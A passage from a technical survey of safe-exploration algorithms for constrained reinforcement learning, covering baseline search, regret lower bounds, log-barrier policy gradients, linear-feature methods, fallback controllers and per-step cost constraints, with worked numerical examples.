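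3. Otherwise compute $\underline\rho$. If $\underline\rho\ge\bar\rho/2$, stop and make $\hat\pi$ the new baseline, with $w$ as the bound on its cost.
4. Otherwise draw between the given baseline and $\hat\pi$ by the mixing rule, in one episode after another, until the agent has run $\hat\pi$ once.

Both stopping tests guarantee a slack of at least $\rho/2$, because $\bar\rho$ is at least $\rho$. Step 4 keeps every episode of the search within the limit, even if the candidate is unsafe. Stradi and colleagues had already shown how to learn a baseline of this quality, but their method allows violations while the agent learns.

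The search does not use rewards, so the policy it returns may earn very little. This does not harm the final result, because S-OPS uses the baseline only to offset the costs of better policies.

### An idle action as the new baseline

Suppose the cost limit is 0.5 and the agent has three actions. A has cost 0.48 and reward 0.4, B has cost 0.6 and reward 1, and an idle action has zero cost and reward. The agent knows only A's cost. A's slack is 0.02, while the Slater margin is 0.5 because the idle action's cost is 0.5 below the limit.

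On its own, the idle action is useless, but it leaves more room for B than any other action. A mixture of A and B can include B only one time in six, and it earns 0.5. A mixture of the idle action and B can include B five times in six, at a cost of exactly 0.5, and it earns 0.83. (With the original A, which costs 0.3, the best mixture of A and B earns 0.8.)

At first, the agent runs a candidate in about one episode in 26. With the widths that MA-OPS uses and $\delta=0.05$, the agent can tell after about 400 tries of the idle action that its cost is below 0.5, and can then run it without drawing A. After about 4,600 tries, its width is 1/6. The pessimistic estimate of $\rho$ is then 0.33, half the optimistic estimate of 0.67, so the search ends. By a rough calculation that assumes accurate averages, the search takes about 23,000 episodes, and the agent draws A in about three quarters of them.

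S-OPS then starts with the idle action as its baseline and with empty visit counts, since MA-OPS does not carry over the data from the search. The agent again knows nothing about B, but it can now run an untested candidate in 40% of episodes instead of 4%. Both algorithms approach the same best policy, the mixture that earns 0.83, so the search affects only how much reward the agent loses along the way.

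Pacchiano and colleagues' ratio $(1-r_0)/d$ falls from 30 for A to 3 for the idle action, which has a certified slack of 0.33. This much slack is well worth giving up a baseline reward of 0.4.

### How long the search takes

The search lasts only as long as the two estimates of $\rho$ are far apart. Whenever the agent continues, $\underline\rho$ is less than half of $\bar\rho$, so the gap $\bar\rho-\underline\rho$ is more than $\rho/2$. After $n$ runs of candidates, the gaps add up to more than $n\rho/2$. But each run adds data on the choices that caused the gap, so the sum grows only as $\sqrt n$, and therefore

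$$\frac{n\rho}{2}\ <\ H^2S\sqrt{An}\qquad\text{or}\qquad n\ <\ \frac{H^4S^2A}{\rho^2},$$

up to constants and logarithms in the second bound. DOPE's opening phase has the same formula with $d$ in place of $\rho$.

The agent also has to wait for the mixing rule to let it run each candidate. The average number of baseline episodes before a run is

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}=\frac{\max\{0,\,w-\tau\}}{d},$$

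which is at most the gap divided by $d$. The gaps add up to at most $H^4S^2A/\rho$ over the whole search, so the search takes at most about

$$\frac{H^4S^2A}{d\rho}$$

episodes. Allowing a wait of $H/d$ episodes for every run would give a count larger by a factor of $H/\rho$. The saving is similar to the one in the new analysis of S-OPS, since the agent waits for long only while its estimates are still poor.

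Suppose the baseline in the media-streaming problem makes 4.9 uses of the fast service and the limit is 5, so $d=0.1$. A policy that never uses the fast service has a cost of 0, so $\rho=5$. The formula gives about 18 million episodes for the search, of which at most 350,000 run a candidate. With the same slack, the opening phase would take 880 million episodes under DOPE and 88 million under DOPE+. These counts leave out constants and logarithms. In the original problem, where the baseline makes 1 use and so has a slack of 4, the search can't achieve much, since no policy has a slack above 5.

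After the search, the agent runs S-OPS with a slack of at least $\rho/2$. Counting a loss of $H$ for every episode of the search, Zuo and Stradi obtain a regret of order

$$\frac{H^3S\sqrt{AK}}{\rho}+\frac{H^5S^3A}{d\rho}.$$

The given baseline's slack appears only in the second term, which doesn't grow with $K$. With $d=0.01$, $\rho=0.5$, a million episodes and all other factors set to 1, the bound is $2{,}000+200$, compared with 100,000 for S-OPS with the given baseline. If the given baseline is already the most cautious policy, $\rho$ equals $d$, so the agent gains nothing from the search and the second term becomes $1/d^2$, as in DOPE+.

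The advantage is smaller when the other factors are included. With 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps, a slack of 0.1, a Slater margin of 5, and only constants and logarithms set to 1, an agent can lose at most 10 per episode. The MA-OPS bound falls below this trivial limit only after about 105 million episodes, the S-OPS bound after about 600 million, and the DOPE+ bound after about 5.5 billion. The second term of the MA-OPS bound, which comes from the search, remains the larger one until about 50 billion episodes, so it would dominate the bound in any realistic run.

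### Two problems that no safe algorithm can avoid

Zuo and Stradi also prove that any algorithm with the zero-violation guarantee has, on some problem, a regret of at least order $\sqrt K/\rho+1/(d\rho)$. The MA-OPS bound therefore has the best possible dependence on $K$, $d$ and $\rho$, up to logarithms. The proof uses a separate construction for each term. Both have a single step, three actions and a cost limit of 0.5, and the agent knows only the baseline action and its cost. Each construction has two possible worlds, which differ only in the costs of the actions.

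| Construction | Action | Reward | Cost in world 1 | Cost in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For $\sqrt K/\rho$ | baseline | 0.5 | $0.5-d$ | $0.5-d$ |
| | lucrative | 1 | $0.5+\epsilon$ | 0.5 |
| | cautious | 0.5 | $0.5-\rho$ | $0.5-\rho$ |
| For $1/(d\rho)$ | baseline | 0 | $0.5-d$ | $0.5-d$ |
| | left | 1 | $0.5-\rho$ | $0.5+2\rho$ |
| | right | 1 | $0.5+2\rho$ | $0.5-\rho$ |

In the construction for $\sqrt K/\rho$, the lucrative action exceeds the limit by a small $\epsilon$ in world 1 and is exactly at the limit in world 2. To be safe in world 1, an agent has to mix in other actions in every episode, with a share of at least $\epsilon/(\epsilon+\rho)$ even if it uses only the cautious one. In world 2 this is unnecessary because always playing the lucrative action is safe and earns the most.

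The proof sets $\epsilon=1/(8\sqrt K)$, which is too small for $K$ episodes of data to reliably distinguish the two worlds, so the agent must take nearly the same precautions in both. In world 2, it loses 0.5 each time it plays another action, and over $K$ episodes it loses at least $\sqrt K/(32\rho)$ with high enough probability. For a million episodes and $\rho=0.1$, that is about 312. A larger Slater margin reduces the loss because the agent can offset the same small excess with fewer plays of the cautious action.

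The construction for $1/(d\rho)$ is about getting away from the baseline. One of the actions "left" and "right" is safe by a wide margin and earns the full reward, and the other one is clearly unsafe. The agent can't hedge by playing each half of the time, since that costs $0.5+\rho/2$ in either world. Until it can tell the worlds apart, it must choose policies that are safe in both, and such a policy plays "left" and "right" with a total probability of at most

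$$\frac{2d}{\rho+2d}.$$

With $d=0.01$ and $\rho=0.1$, this is one episode in six. The cost of each of the two actions differs by $3\rho$ between the worlds, so a single try gives information of order $\rho^2$. The agent may try them at a rate of order $d/\rho$, so it gains information of order $d\rho$ per episode. It therefore has to stay close to the baseline for on the order of $1/(d\rho)$ episodes, and it loses at least 2/3 in each.

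With $d=0$ the allowed probability is zero, so the agent plays the baseline forever and learns nothing, even though each world has an action that is safe by a margin of $\rho$ and earns 1 more per episode. A positive Slater margin therefore can't make up for a baseline without slack.

The upper and lower bounds match only in their growth rates. The constant in the lower bound for the second construction is 1/1152, so with $d=0.01$ and $\rho=0.1$ the lower bound on total loss is less than 1. The theorem also covers only Slater margins up to 1/8.

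### Whether random rewards make the problem easier

MA-OPS is designed for rewards that an adversary may change between episodes, while OptPess-LP and DOPE+ assume random rewards with fixed averages. The lower bound holds in both settings, because in both constructions used to prove it, each action's reward is a fixed number known in advance and only the costs are random.

MA-OPS also works with random rewards, because they are a special case of arbitrary ones. The difference between realised and average rewards adds a term of order $H\sqrt K$, which is no larger than the leading term of MA-OPS's regret bound. The dependence on $K$, $d$ and $\rho$ is therefore the same in both settings, up to logarithms. The leading terms of the bounds for OptPess-LP and DOPE+ are larger than the lower bound by a factor of $\rho/d$. It is an open question whether their regret is really that large or their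 proofs are too loose.

Pacchiano and colleagues proved a lower bound for random rewards that contains the term $(1-r_0)/d^2$. The term is consistent with $1/(d\rho)$ because the baseline in their construction is the most cautious policy, so $d$ equals $\rho$.

Stradi and colleagues proved that the regret term $\sqrt K/\rho$ is unavoidable for any algorithm whose total violation, counting only the positive parts, grows more slowly than $\sqrt K$, even if that total isn't zero. The result doesn't cover OptCMDP, whose violations may grow as fast as $\sqrt K$ and whose regret bound has no $1/\rho$ factor.

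The Slater margin matters even when the agent may explore with unsafe policies. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* considers an agent that has to deliver one good policy at the end. Under relaxed feasibility, this policy may exceed the constraint limit by a small amount, and under strict feasibility it may not exceed the limit at all. According to Zuo and Stradi, the known bounds on the data needed for strict feasibility grow as $1/\rho^2$. The slack $d$ doesn't affect these bounds because the agent doesn't need a baseline to explore.

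### The gaps in H, S and A

The lower bound comes from constructions with one step and three actions, so it doesn't show how a safe agent's regret must grow with the size of the problem. The only lower bound that includes $H$, $S$ and $A$ is for problems without a constraint.

| Result | Leading term | Term that doesn't grow with $K$ |
|---|---|---|
| DOPE+ | $H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}/d$ | $H^5S^3A/d^2$ |
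| S-OPS, 2026 analysis | $H^3S\sqrt{AK}/d$ | $H^4S^3A/d$ |
| MA-OPS | $H^3S\sqrt{AK}/\rho$ | $H^5S^3A/(d\rho)$ |
| Lower bound for safe algorithms | $\sqrt K/\rho$ | $1/(d\rho)$ |
| Lower bound, no constraint | $H^{1.5}\sqrt{SAK}$ | none |

The leading term for MA-OPS is larger than the unconstrained lower bound by a factor of $\sqrt{HS}$ when $\rho$ is a fixed share of $H$. For DOPE+, the factor is $\sqrt S$ when $d$ is a fixed share of $H$. MA-OPS therefore has the smaller leading term only when $\rho$ is more than $\sqrt H$ times $d$. With 100 steps, the most cautious policy's slack would have to be more than ten times the baseline's. The number of constraints affects the leading term of MA-OPS only logarithmically.

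The extra $\sqrt H$ seems to come from S-OPS rather than the search. Since the search ignores rewards, an agent could in principle pass the new baseline to DOPE+ instead when rewards are random, which should give a leading term of $H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}/\rho$. Zuo and Stradi pair the search only with S-OPS. The remaining factor of $\sqrt S$ appears in all of these algorithms, but there is no proof that a safe agent must incur it. It is also unknown whether $1/\rho$ must multiply the full unconstrained bound or whether some algorithm could put them in separate terms.

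## Safe starts when the states cannot be listed

The tabular algorithms keep a visit count for every choice and solve a linear program over all states. For a problem with 100 states, 3 actions and 4 steps, DOPE's program has 120,000 unknowns, and Kitamura and colleagues estimate that its constraint matrices have at least $10^{10}$ entries. An agent that steers by camera images hardly ever sees the same state twice, so it can't rely on visit counts.

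When the states cannot be listed, an agent can search directly over the parameters of a policy, without a model of the environment. It can also describe states by a short list of features, so that what it learns in one state carries over to others. Both approaches start from a strictly safe baseline, but their requirements for that baseline differ.

### A barrier at the cost limit

Let a vector $\theta$ describe the policy, such as the weights of a neural network that turns a state into action probabilities. A policy-gradient method runs the current policy, estimates how small changes in $\theta$ would affect its reward, and moves $\theta$ a small step in the direction estimated to increase it. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2023) adds a cost limit to this method. The problems it studies have no fixed length, and rewards and costs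 at step $t$ are multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1.

Write $g(\theta)=\tau-V_c^{\theta}$ for the margin, the distance between the policy's expected cost and the limit. The agent climbs the function

$$B_\eta(\theta)=V_r^{\theta}+\eta\log g(\theta),\qquad \nabla B_\eta=\nabla V_r^{\theta}+\eta\,\frac{\nabla g(\theta)}{g(\theta)},$$

with one logarithm for each constraint if there are several. The logarithm falls without bound as the margin approaches zero, which is why it is called a log barrier. Far from the limit, the reward term dominates the gradient. Near the limit, the division by $g$ makes the second term dominate, and it points back towards safety.

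In the running example, a policy that plays B with probability $p$ earns $0.4+0.6p$ and has a margin of $0.2-0.3p$. The barrier function is highest where the margin equals $\eta/2$. With $\eta=0.01$, that means playing B with probability 0.65 and earning 0.79, which is exactly $\eta$ less than the 0.8 earned by the best safe policy. Ni and Kamgarpour's general bound also includes a loss of $\eta$ for each constraint, plus further errors.

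### Steps that cannot cross the limit

A barrier alone doesn't keep the agent safe, because a long enough step jumps over it. Ni and Kamgarpour therefore compute the step size from the data at every iteration. Let $a$ be a lower confidence bound on the margin, $b$ an upper confidence bound on how fast the margin changes in the direction of the step, and $M$ a known bound on the curvature of the expected reward and cost. For one constraint, the step size is

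$$s=\min\Big\{\frac{1}{\hat M},\ \frac{a}{\sqrt{Ma}+2b}\cdot\frac{1}{\|\hat\nabla B_\eta\|}\Big\},\qquad \hat M=M+\frac{10M\eta}{a}+\frac{8\eta b^2}{a^2}.$$

The second term in the minimum caps $x$, the distance that $\theta$ moves, at $a/(\sqrt{Ma}+2b)$. Over that distance the margin shrinks by at most $bx+Mx^2/2$, which is never more than $a/2$. A single step can therefore use up at most half of the margin that the agent is sure of. The first term keeps the step short enough for the barrier function to rise.

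Repeatedly halving the margin could still bring the agent arbitrarily close to the limit. The barrier prevents this, and Ni and Kamgarpour prove that with high probability the margin stays above a fixed multiple of $\eta$ in every iteration.

The safety proof uses three assumptions:

- The agent knows a starting point $\theta_0$ whose policy is strictly safe.
- Small changes in $\theta$ have a bounded effect on the logarithms of the action probabilities, which gives the constant $M$.
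- Whenever the policy is close to the limit, some change in $\theta$ moves it away at a guaranteed rate $\ell$. Without this condition the margin can become as small as $e^{-1/\eta}$, too small for any realistic amount of data to measure.

The agent ends near the best safe policy if two more assumptions hold. The policy must stay random enough to keep exploring, and the family of policies must be rich enough to come close to the best one. Softmax policies, which choose each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of a score, violate the first assumption as they approach a deterministic policy.

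The baseline must already play B sometimes. With a softmax policy in the running example, the gradient is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so an agent that starts by always playing A has a zero gradient and its policy never changes. A baseline that plays B a tenth of the time has an expected cost of at most 0.37, even if B costs 1, so a slack of 0.2 is enough to add this randomness before learning starts. The baseline must also be a policy that $\theta$ can represent. Someone would first have to copy an engineer's hand-written rule into a network and check that the copy is still safe.

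### The price in samples

The algorithm, called LB-SGD, needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-6}$ samples to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe reward, up to logarithms and the error from an imperfect policy family. It takes about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ iterations, each with about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ trajectories. Each iteration needs so many trajectories because the gradient includes a term divided by the margin, so when the margin is small near the limit, a small error in estimating it becomes a large error in the gradient.

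Ni and Kamgarpour compare this with earlier policy-gradient methods. The last column sets every factor other than $\varepsilon$ to 1.

| Algorithm | Guarantee on violations | Needs a simulator | Samples | $\varepsilon=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PD-ANPG | average violation at most of order $\varepsilon$ | yes | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | 1,000 |
| C-NPG-PDA | average violation zero | no | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | 10,000 |
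| LB-SGD | every iterate safe, with high probability | no | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ | 1,000,000 |
| RPG-PD | last policy safe | yes | $\varepsilon^{-14}$ | $10^{14}$ |

They attribute the extra factor of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ over C-NPG-PDA to the requirement of staying safe during learning. There is no matching lower bound, and they leave open whether the factor is inherent to the problem or comes from their analysis.

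The full bound also contains the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-10-12m}$ for $m$ constraints. With one constraint and $\gamma=0.9$, this is $10^{22}$, so the theorem doesn't give a usable number of samples. The experiment used far fewer, on a 6-by-6 grid with four actions, two constraints and $\gamma=0.7$. The agent ran 3,000 trajectories per iteration for 4,000 iterations, a total of 12 million. By then its policy was about 0.02 from the limit, while RPG-PD's was about 0.5 away.

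All three algorithms in the test stayed safe, but only LB-SGD did so without hand-tuned step sizes. IPO, which uses the same barrier with a fixed step, learned faster than LB-SGD once tuned and came closer to the best reward. The adaptive rule is therefore useful mainly when the unsafe trials that tuning involves are unacceptable. Ni and Kamgarpour note that any of these algorithms may occasionally take a bad step. They recover by returning to an earlier iterate, collecting more data there and taking a smaller step.

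The guarantee covers the iterates, but some methods also run other policies to gather data. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) train policies on people's judgements instead of measured rewards and costs. They estimate a gradient by running slightly altered copies of the current policy and having people compare the results, and they prove that these copies also stay within the limits. Their baseline might be a language model already fine-tuned to meet every harmlessness threshold with some margin.

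They need about $\varepsilon^{-6}+W^3\varepsilon^{-5}$ trajectories for a policy with $W$ parameters. The first term matches Ni and Kamgarpour's count, but at $\varepsilon=0.01$ the second is larger with only five parameters, and a language model has billions of parameters. In their experiments, on a synthetic problem and a language-model task, the barrier method kept a positive margin throughout training. The comparison method repeatedly crossed the limit, although it came closer to the best reward.

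### Features that states share

LB-SGD discards its data after each update. A model allows an agent to reuse them, and Kitamura and colleagues show how to build one without listing the states. They assume a known function $\phi(s,a)$ that describes each state-action pair by $D$ numbers, called features. Rewards, costs and transition probabilities must all be linear in these features:

$$P_h(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)^{\top}\mu_h(s'),$$

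where the agent doesn't know $\mu_h$. If the features are non-negative and sum to 1, each choice behaves like a blend of $D$ basic types. The agent then has to learn only about the types, however many states there are. For simplicity, Kitamura and colleagues assume that it knows the rewards and costs.

The visit count has a natural replacement. With $\Lambda_h$ equal to the identity matrix plus the sum of $\phi\phi^{\top}$ over all past choices at step $h$, the uncertainty about a choice is proportional to

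$$\beta_h(s,a)=\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^{\top}\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)}.$$

If every choice had its own feature, this quantity would equal $1/\sqrt{1+N}$ after $N$ visits. When choices share features, it also shrinks whenever the agent makes a similar choice.

The agent works backwards from the last step and estimates future rewards and costs by regression on the features. It needs values only at states it has visited, so the amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of states. It adds a multiple of $\beta$ to the estimated cost and clips the result to the range a cost can take. Clipping makes the estimates nonlinear in the occupancy measure, so the linear program can't be used even for a small problem.

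### A search for the weight on safety

Kitamura and colleagues replace the program with a family of softmax policies. Written for a cost limit, the policies are

$$\pi_h^{\lambda}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \exp\Big\{\frac1\kappa\Big[\bar Q_r(s,a)+Q_{\dagger}(s,a)-\lambda\,\bar Q_c(s,a)\Big]\Big\}.$$

Here $\bar Q_r$ is the optimistic estimate of future reward and $\bar Q_c$ the pessimistic estimate of future cost. $Q_{\dagger}$ is an extra exploration bonus that makes up for the pessimism, as the factor $H/d$ does in the tabular algorithms. The weight on safety is $\lambda\ge 0$, and a small $\kappa$ makes the policy nearly deterministic.

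The running example shows why the policy must keep some randomness. With known costs, A scores $0.4-0.3\lambda$ and B scores $1-0.6\lambda$. An agent that always took the higher score would switch from B to A at $\lambda=2$ and never mix them, though the best safe policy is a mixture. With $\kappa=0.1$, the softmax policy shifts smoothly from B to A as $\lambda$ rises, and it plays B two thirds of the time at $\lambda\approx1.77$.

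In each episode the agent looks for the smallest weight that passes the safety test:

1. Compute the policy for the largest allowed weight, $C_\lambda$. If its pessimistic cost exceeds the limit, run the baseline.
2. Otherwise, compute the policy for $\lambda=0$. If it passes the test, run it.
3. Otherwise, repeatedly halve the interval between a weight that fails and a weight that passes. After a fixed number of halvings, run the policy for the weight that passes.

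The search relies on a larger weight giving a safer policy. Kitamura and colleagues prove this for exact values, but it can fail for estimated ones. Safety doesn't depend on this property, since the chosen policy must still pass the test.

Reward does depend on a precise search, because the effect of a tiny change in $\lambda$ can multiply from step to step. The bound on this effect grows like $(KH)^H$, which is about $10^{18}$ for $K = 10{,}000$ episodes of $H = 4$ steps. About 60 halvings are enough to cancel a factor of that size. The earlier algorithm by Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff, which also allows violations, needs computing time of order $K^H$.

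OptPess-LP tests the baseline itself, but this agent doesn't. Kitamura and colleagues prove that if the policy for the largest weight fails, the agent must still be uncertain about the choices the baseline makes. Each run of the baseline reduces that uncertainty, so the agent needs only about $D^3H^4/d^2$ such runs, up to logarithmic factors. The baseline can take any form, because the agent only has to be able to run it and know its slack.

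The regret is of order

$$\frac{H^4\sqrt{D^5K}}{d}+H^2\sqrt{D^3K}+\frac{D^3H^4}{d^2}.$$

The middle term is the regret of a standard algorithm for the same problem without a constraint, so requiring safety multiplies the leading term by $DH^2/d$. With 5 features, 4 steps, a slack of 1 and all constants set to 1, the bound becomes informative only after about 13 million episodes.

Averaged over 10 runs, the new algorithm had no violations and sublinear regret on three test problems: a random one with 5 states, a media-streaming one with a buffer of 5 packets, and a random linear one with 100 states and 5 features. DOPE was also safe on the two small problems, but its program was too large for the third. The algorithm by Ghosh and colleagues consistently exceeded the limit. The new algorithm stopped using the baseline after about 10,000 episodes.

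These runs don't test the theorem closely. The theorem multiplies $\beta$ by a factor of order $DH$, which is 20 in the linear problem, while the experiments used a factor of 1 or 2. The features were also exactly right by construction. If the real transitions are not linear in the chosen features, the regression has an error that more data can't remove, and the safety proof no longer applies. The method also assumes that every episode starts in the same state, and it handles only one constraint, because with several the agent would have to search over a vector of weights.

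### Handing control back during an episode

Robots rarely come with exact features, so in deep reinforcement learning the agent learns a model with neural networks. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, keep a safe baseline that can take over from the learned policy at any step. Before each action, their algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost of the episode so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the baseline to the end. If the total is below the limit, the agent takes the learned action. Otherwise the baseline acts.

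Suppose the limit is 10 and the episode has cost 4 so far. If taking an action and then following the baseline would cost at most another 5, the agent may take the action. If it would cost up to 6.5, the baseline takes over.

SOOPER requires more of the baseline than the tabular algorithms do. They need its expected cost only from the start of an episode, whereas SOOPER may use the baseline in any state the learner has reached. Wendl and colleagues therefore assume that, from every state, the baseline's expected future cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy. A baseline that drives carefully but can't recover from a skid would not meet this assumption.

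They state a theorem that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. In random environments, however, the rule can let the expected cost exceed the limit, because it adds costs already incurred to expected future costs. Suppose the limit is 0.5, the baseline costs nothing, and at each of ten steps the learner can take a gamble that costs 1 with probability 0.45. At the first step the rule compares 0.45 with 0.5 and allows the gamble. As long as no cost has occurred, the total so far is zero and the rule allows the gamble again, so the baseline takes over only after the first cost. About one episode in 400 gets through all ten steps without a cost, so the expected cost is above 0.99, nearly twice the limit.

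The theorem assumes smooth dynamics with Gaussian noise, which allow a close version of this example, so it doesn't appear to hold as stated. The problem disappears if the environment is deterministic. It would also disappear if the agent added the expected extra cost of each departure from the baseline to a running total and never lowered that total after good luck, because the agent in the example could then gamble only once.

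The learner trains in the learned model, where a simulated episode ends as soon as the baseline would take over. The learner then receives a pessimistic estimate of the baseline's future reward, so it gains by avoiding the handover whenever it can safely do better. This turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one that standard deep learning methods can handle. A bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain makes the learner explore.

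Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, training baselines under altered dynamics and then letting the agent learn under the true dynamics. They estimated costs from batches of 128 trajectories and repeated each experiment five times. SOOPER's measured cost stayed within the limit throughout learning on all five tasks. It also stayed within the limit on a pole-balancing task with 64-by-64 images and on a navigation task whose baseline came from 2 million recorded transitions. They then trained it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three obstacles, controlled at 60 steps per second. Starting from a baseline trained in a simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward and stayed within the cost limit in tests over five runs.

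### What neural networks leave of the guarantee

Wendl and colleagues prove their results for a model whose error bars contain the true dynamics everywhere, with high probability. In their experiments, they train several neural networks and use the differences between the networks' predictions as the error bar. They report that this gave reliable estimates, but it isn't guaranteed to. Networks trained on the same data can make similar predictions and still be wrong about a situation the data doesn't cover.

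The size of the safety penalty is also a problem. The theorem multiplies the model's uncertainty by a factor that contains $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. For a system with six state variables, $\gamma=0.99$, noise of 0.1 and the remaining constants set to 1, the factor is about 3,400. An uncertainty of 0.001 would add 3.4 to the estimated cost of every step, although no step can cost more than 1.

The fallback rule carries over, since it needs only an estimate of the baseline's future cost and a running total. The guarantee with probability $1-\delta$ is lost, because it depends on error bars that nobody has proved correct. With neural networks, the evidence for safety is therefore the average cost measured over a finite number of runs on the tasks tested.

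Vignola and colleagues regard the tightened constraints of methods like SOOPER as too conservative and their exploration bonuses as hard to tune. Their algorithm draws many complete models at random from those the data allow and requires the policy to meet a tightened limit in every one. If the sample is large enough, at least one model is close to the true system. The number of models their formula requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With six variables, a prior error bound of $B=2$ and $\delta=0.05$, it is at least 490,000. In practice, they find that far fewer are enough. They use a small set of neural networks for the larger simulated tasks and the hardware tests, but their proof covers only Gaussian processes, a statistical model with computable error bars.

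A fallback can also work without a limit on the total cost. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) fine-tunes a robot's manipulation policy and switches to a recovery policy whenever the predicted risk of the next action exceeds a threshold. The threshold applies to each action separately, so a safe start to the episode doesn't allow riskier actions later.

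## When every single step must be safe

An episode can stay within its expected cost limit and still contain a dangerous step. Suppose an episode has ten steps and a cost limit of 1. A policy that incurs a cost of 0.9 at the fourth step and none at the others is within the limit. An engineer who wants no step to cost more than 0.1 would reject that policy but accept one that incurs a cost of 0.1 at every step.

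The stricter requirement, often called an instantaneous constraint, is

$$c_h(s_h,a_h)\le\tau\quad\text{at every step of every episode},$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the whole learning process. Here $\tau$ is the limit for one step. The cost $c_h(s,a)$ is still an average for that state and action, so a single outcome can be worse.

Whether each step needs its own limit depends on the hazard. Kitamura and colleagues consider such a limit too conservative for a drone's energy use, because a brief surge of power does no harm as long as the battery doesn't run out. But a collision at one step does damage that careful driving at the other steps can't undo.

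### Rare states

Li and colleagues also prove zero violation for an intermediate requirement, which limits the expected cost of each step, averaged over the states the policy may be in. Each of these limits is an ordinary episode limit in which all other steps have zero cost, so one strictly safe policy with known costs is again enough prior knowledge.

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still be unsafe in rare states. If it reaches an icy bridge at the fourth step in 1% of episodes and incurs a cost of 1 there, the bridge adds only 0.01 to that step's expected cost. The policy can therefore satisfy an average limit of 0.1 while violating a limit that applies in every state it visits.

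Assigning a cost of 1 to each step over the step limit and allowing an expected total of 0 turns the state-by-state requirement into an episode limit. But no policy has a total below 0, so every safe baseline has zero slack and the agent can never leave it. The slack has to come instead from individual actions whose costs are below the step limit.

### A state the baseline never visits

Knowing one safe policy is not enough, because it doesn't identify a safe action in the states that the policy never reaches. Suppose an episode has two steps and the cost limit is 0.4. The baseline turns left at the first step and reaches state X, where it takes an action with a cost of 0. Turning right also has a cost of 0 but leads to state Y, where the agent can earn 1 more unit of reward. Y has two actions, one with a cost of 0 and one with a cost of 1, and the agent doesn't know which is which.

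Under a limit of 0.4 on the whole episode, the agent can turn right in two episodes out of five, whatever it does in Y, to learn which action is safe. Under the step limit, turning right less often doesn't help, because the limit applies in full whenever the agent is in Y. The agent can't guarantee a safe first choice there, for the same reason that an agent without prior knowledge can't guarantee a safe first episode, so it must always turn left and lose 1 per episode.

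There are two ways to supply the missing knowledge. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) assumes that the agent knows a safe action in every state, with a known cost strictly below the limit. The paper suggests using a company's current strategy, or an action with very low cost and possibly low reward. This assumption also rules out dead ends, because the agent has a safe action wherever it lands.

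Some systems have dead ends. A car that enters a bend too fast may have no safe action left, even though accelerating on the straight before it was safe. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, therefore assume that the agent knows a set of safe transitions that it can follow from start to finish, and the cost of each. The agent must also know which next states are possible after every action in every state, though not how likely they are.

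Shi and colleagues explain why the agent needs this list of unsafe states. The agent may never try the best action if the list wrongly includes a safe state, and it may enter an unsafe state if the list omits one.

Which assumption to choose depends on what engineers can provide. Amani and colleagues require a fallback that works everywhere, such as a brake, but no knowledge of where actions lead. Shi and colleagues require only one safe route, but engineers must also know everywhere that actions off that route could lead. Even with this knowledge, the agent in the example doesn't know what to do in Y. It can learn what to do there without entering Y only if the costs in Y depend on features that Y shares with states it has visited.

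### One algorithm, step by step

SLUCB-QVI, the algorithm of Amani and colleagues, assumes that rewards, costs and transitions are linear in $D$ known features of each state-action pair. The agent knows the cost $c_0$ of the safe action in the current state. It splits the features of any other action into $x$ times the safe action's features and a remainder $\phi_\perp$ orthogonal to them. Because costs are linear, the first part has cost $x c_0$, and the agent has to estimate only the cost of the remainder.

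1. From the data of earlier episodes, estimate the vector $\hat\gamma_h$ that converts features into cost at step $h$.
2. Certify an action if
$$x\,c_0+\hat\gamma_h^{\top}\phi_\perp+m\,\|\phi_\perp\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}\le\tau ,$$
where the last term is the uncertainty about the remainder, multiplied by a factor $m$.
3. Working backwards from the last step, estimate the future reward of each certified action and add an exploration bonus.
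4. Run the episode, taking the certified action with the highest estimate in each state.

The safe action always passes the test because its remainder is zero and $x$ is 1, so the left side equals $c_0$. The agent therefore doesn't need an opening phase like that of OptPess-LP or DOPE.

The agent must also be able to move gradually from the safe action towards a better one. Amani and colleagues assume that the available actions are star-convex, meaning that every blend of the safe action and any other available action is also available. In the running example, A costs 0.3 and the limit is 0.5. If A and B were the two ends of a speed control and the pessimistic cost of B were 0.78, the agent could move up to 41% of the way to B. Without intermediate settings, it would have to stay at A, even if B were in fact safe.

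The size of the bonus comes from the argument that gave $H/d$ for whole episodes, applied in each state separately, with blends of actions in place of mixtures of policies. Amani and colleagues multiply the ordinary bonus by $1+2H/(\tau-c_0)$. With $d$ now denoting the smallest slack of the known safe action in any state at any step, their regret bound is of order

$$\frac{H^3\sqrt{D^3K}}{d}.$$

A single state whose safe action is close to the limit can therefore increase the bound for the whole problem. With 5 features, 10 steps, a slack of 0.2 and all constants set to 1, the bound becomes informative after about 31 million episodes.

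If the agent doesn't know the cost of a safe action, it can estimate that cost by repeating the action, but it has to estimate the slack separately for each pair of state and step. With a slack of 0.2 and 10,000 episodes, the formula requires at least 3,700 repetitions per pair, which is infeasible when states rarely recur.

A second version of the algorithm draws its action at random and limits the expected cost in each state. It doesn't need star-convexity, because it can adjust the expected cost by changing the probabilities. In the running example, this version can play B two thirds of the time, while the original can never play B because its cost of 0.6 is over the limit.

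### An error in the proof, and roads without a middle speed

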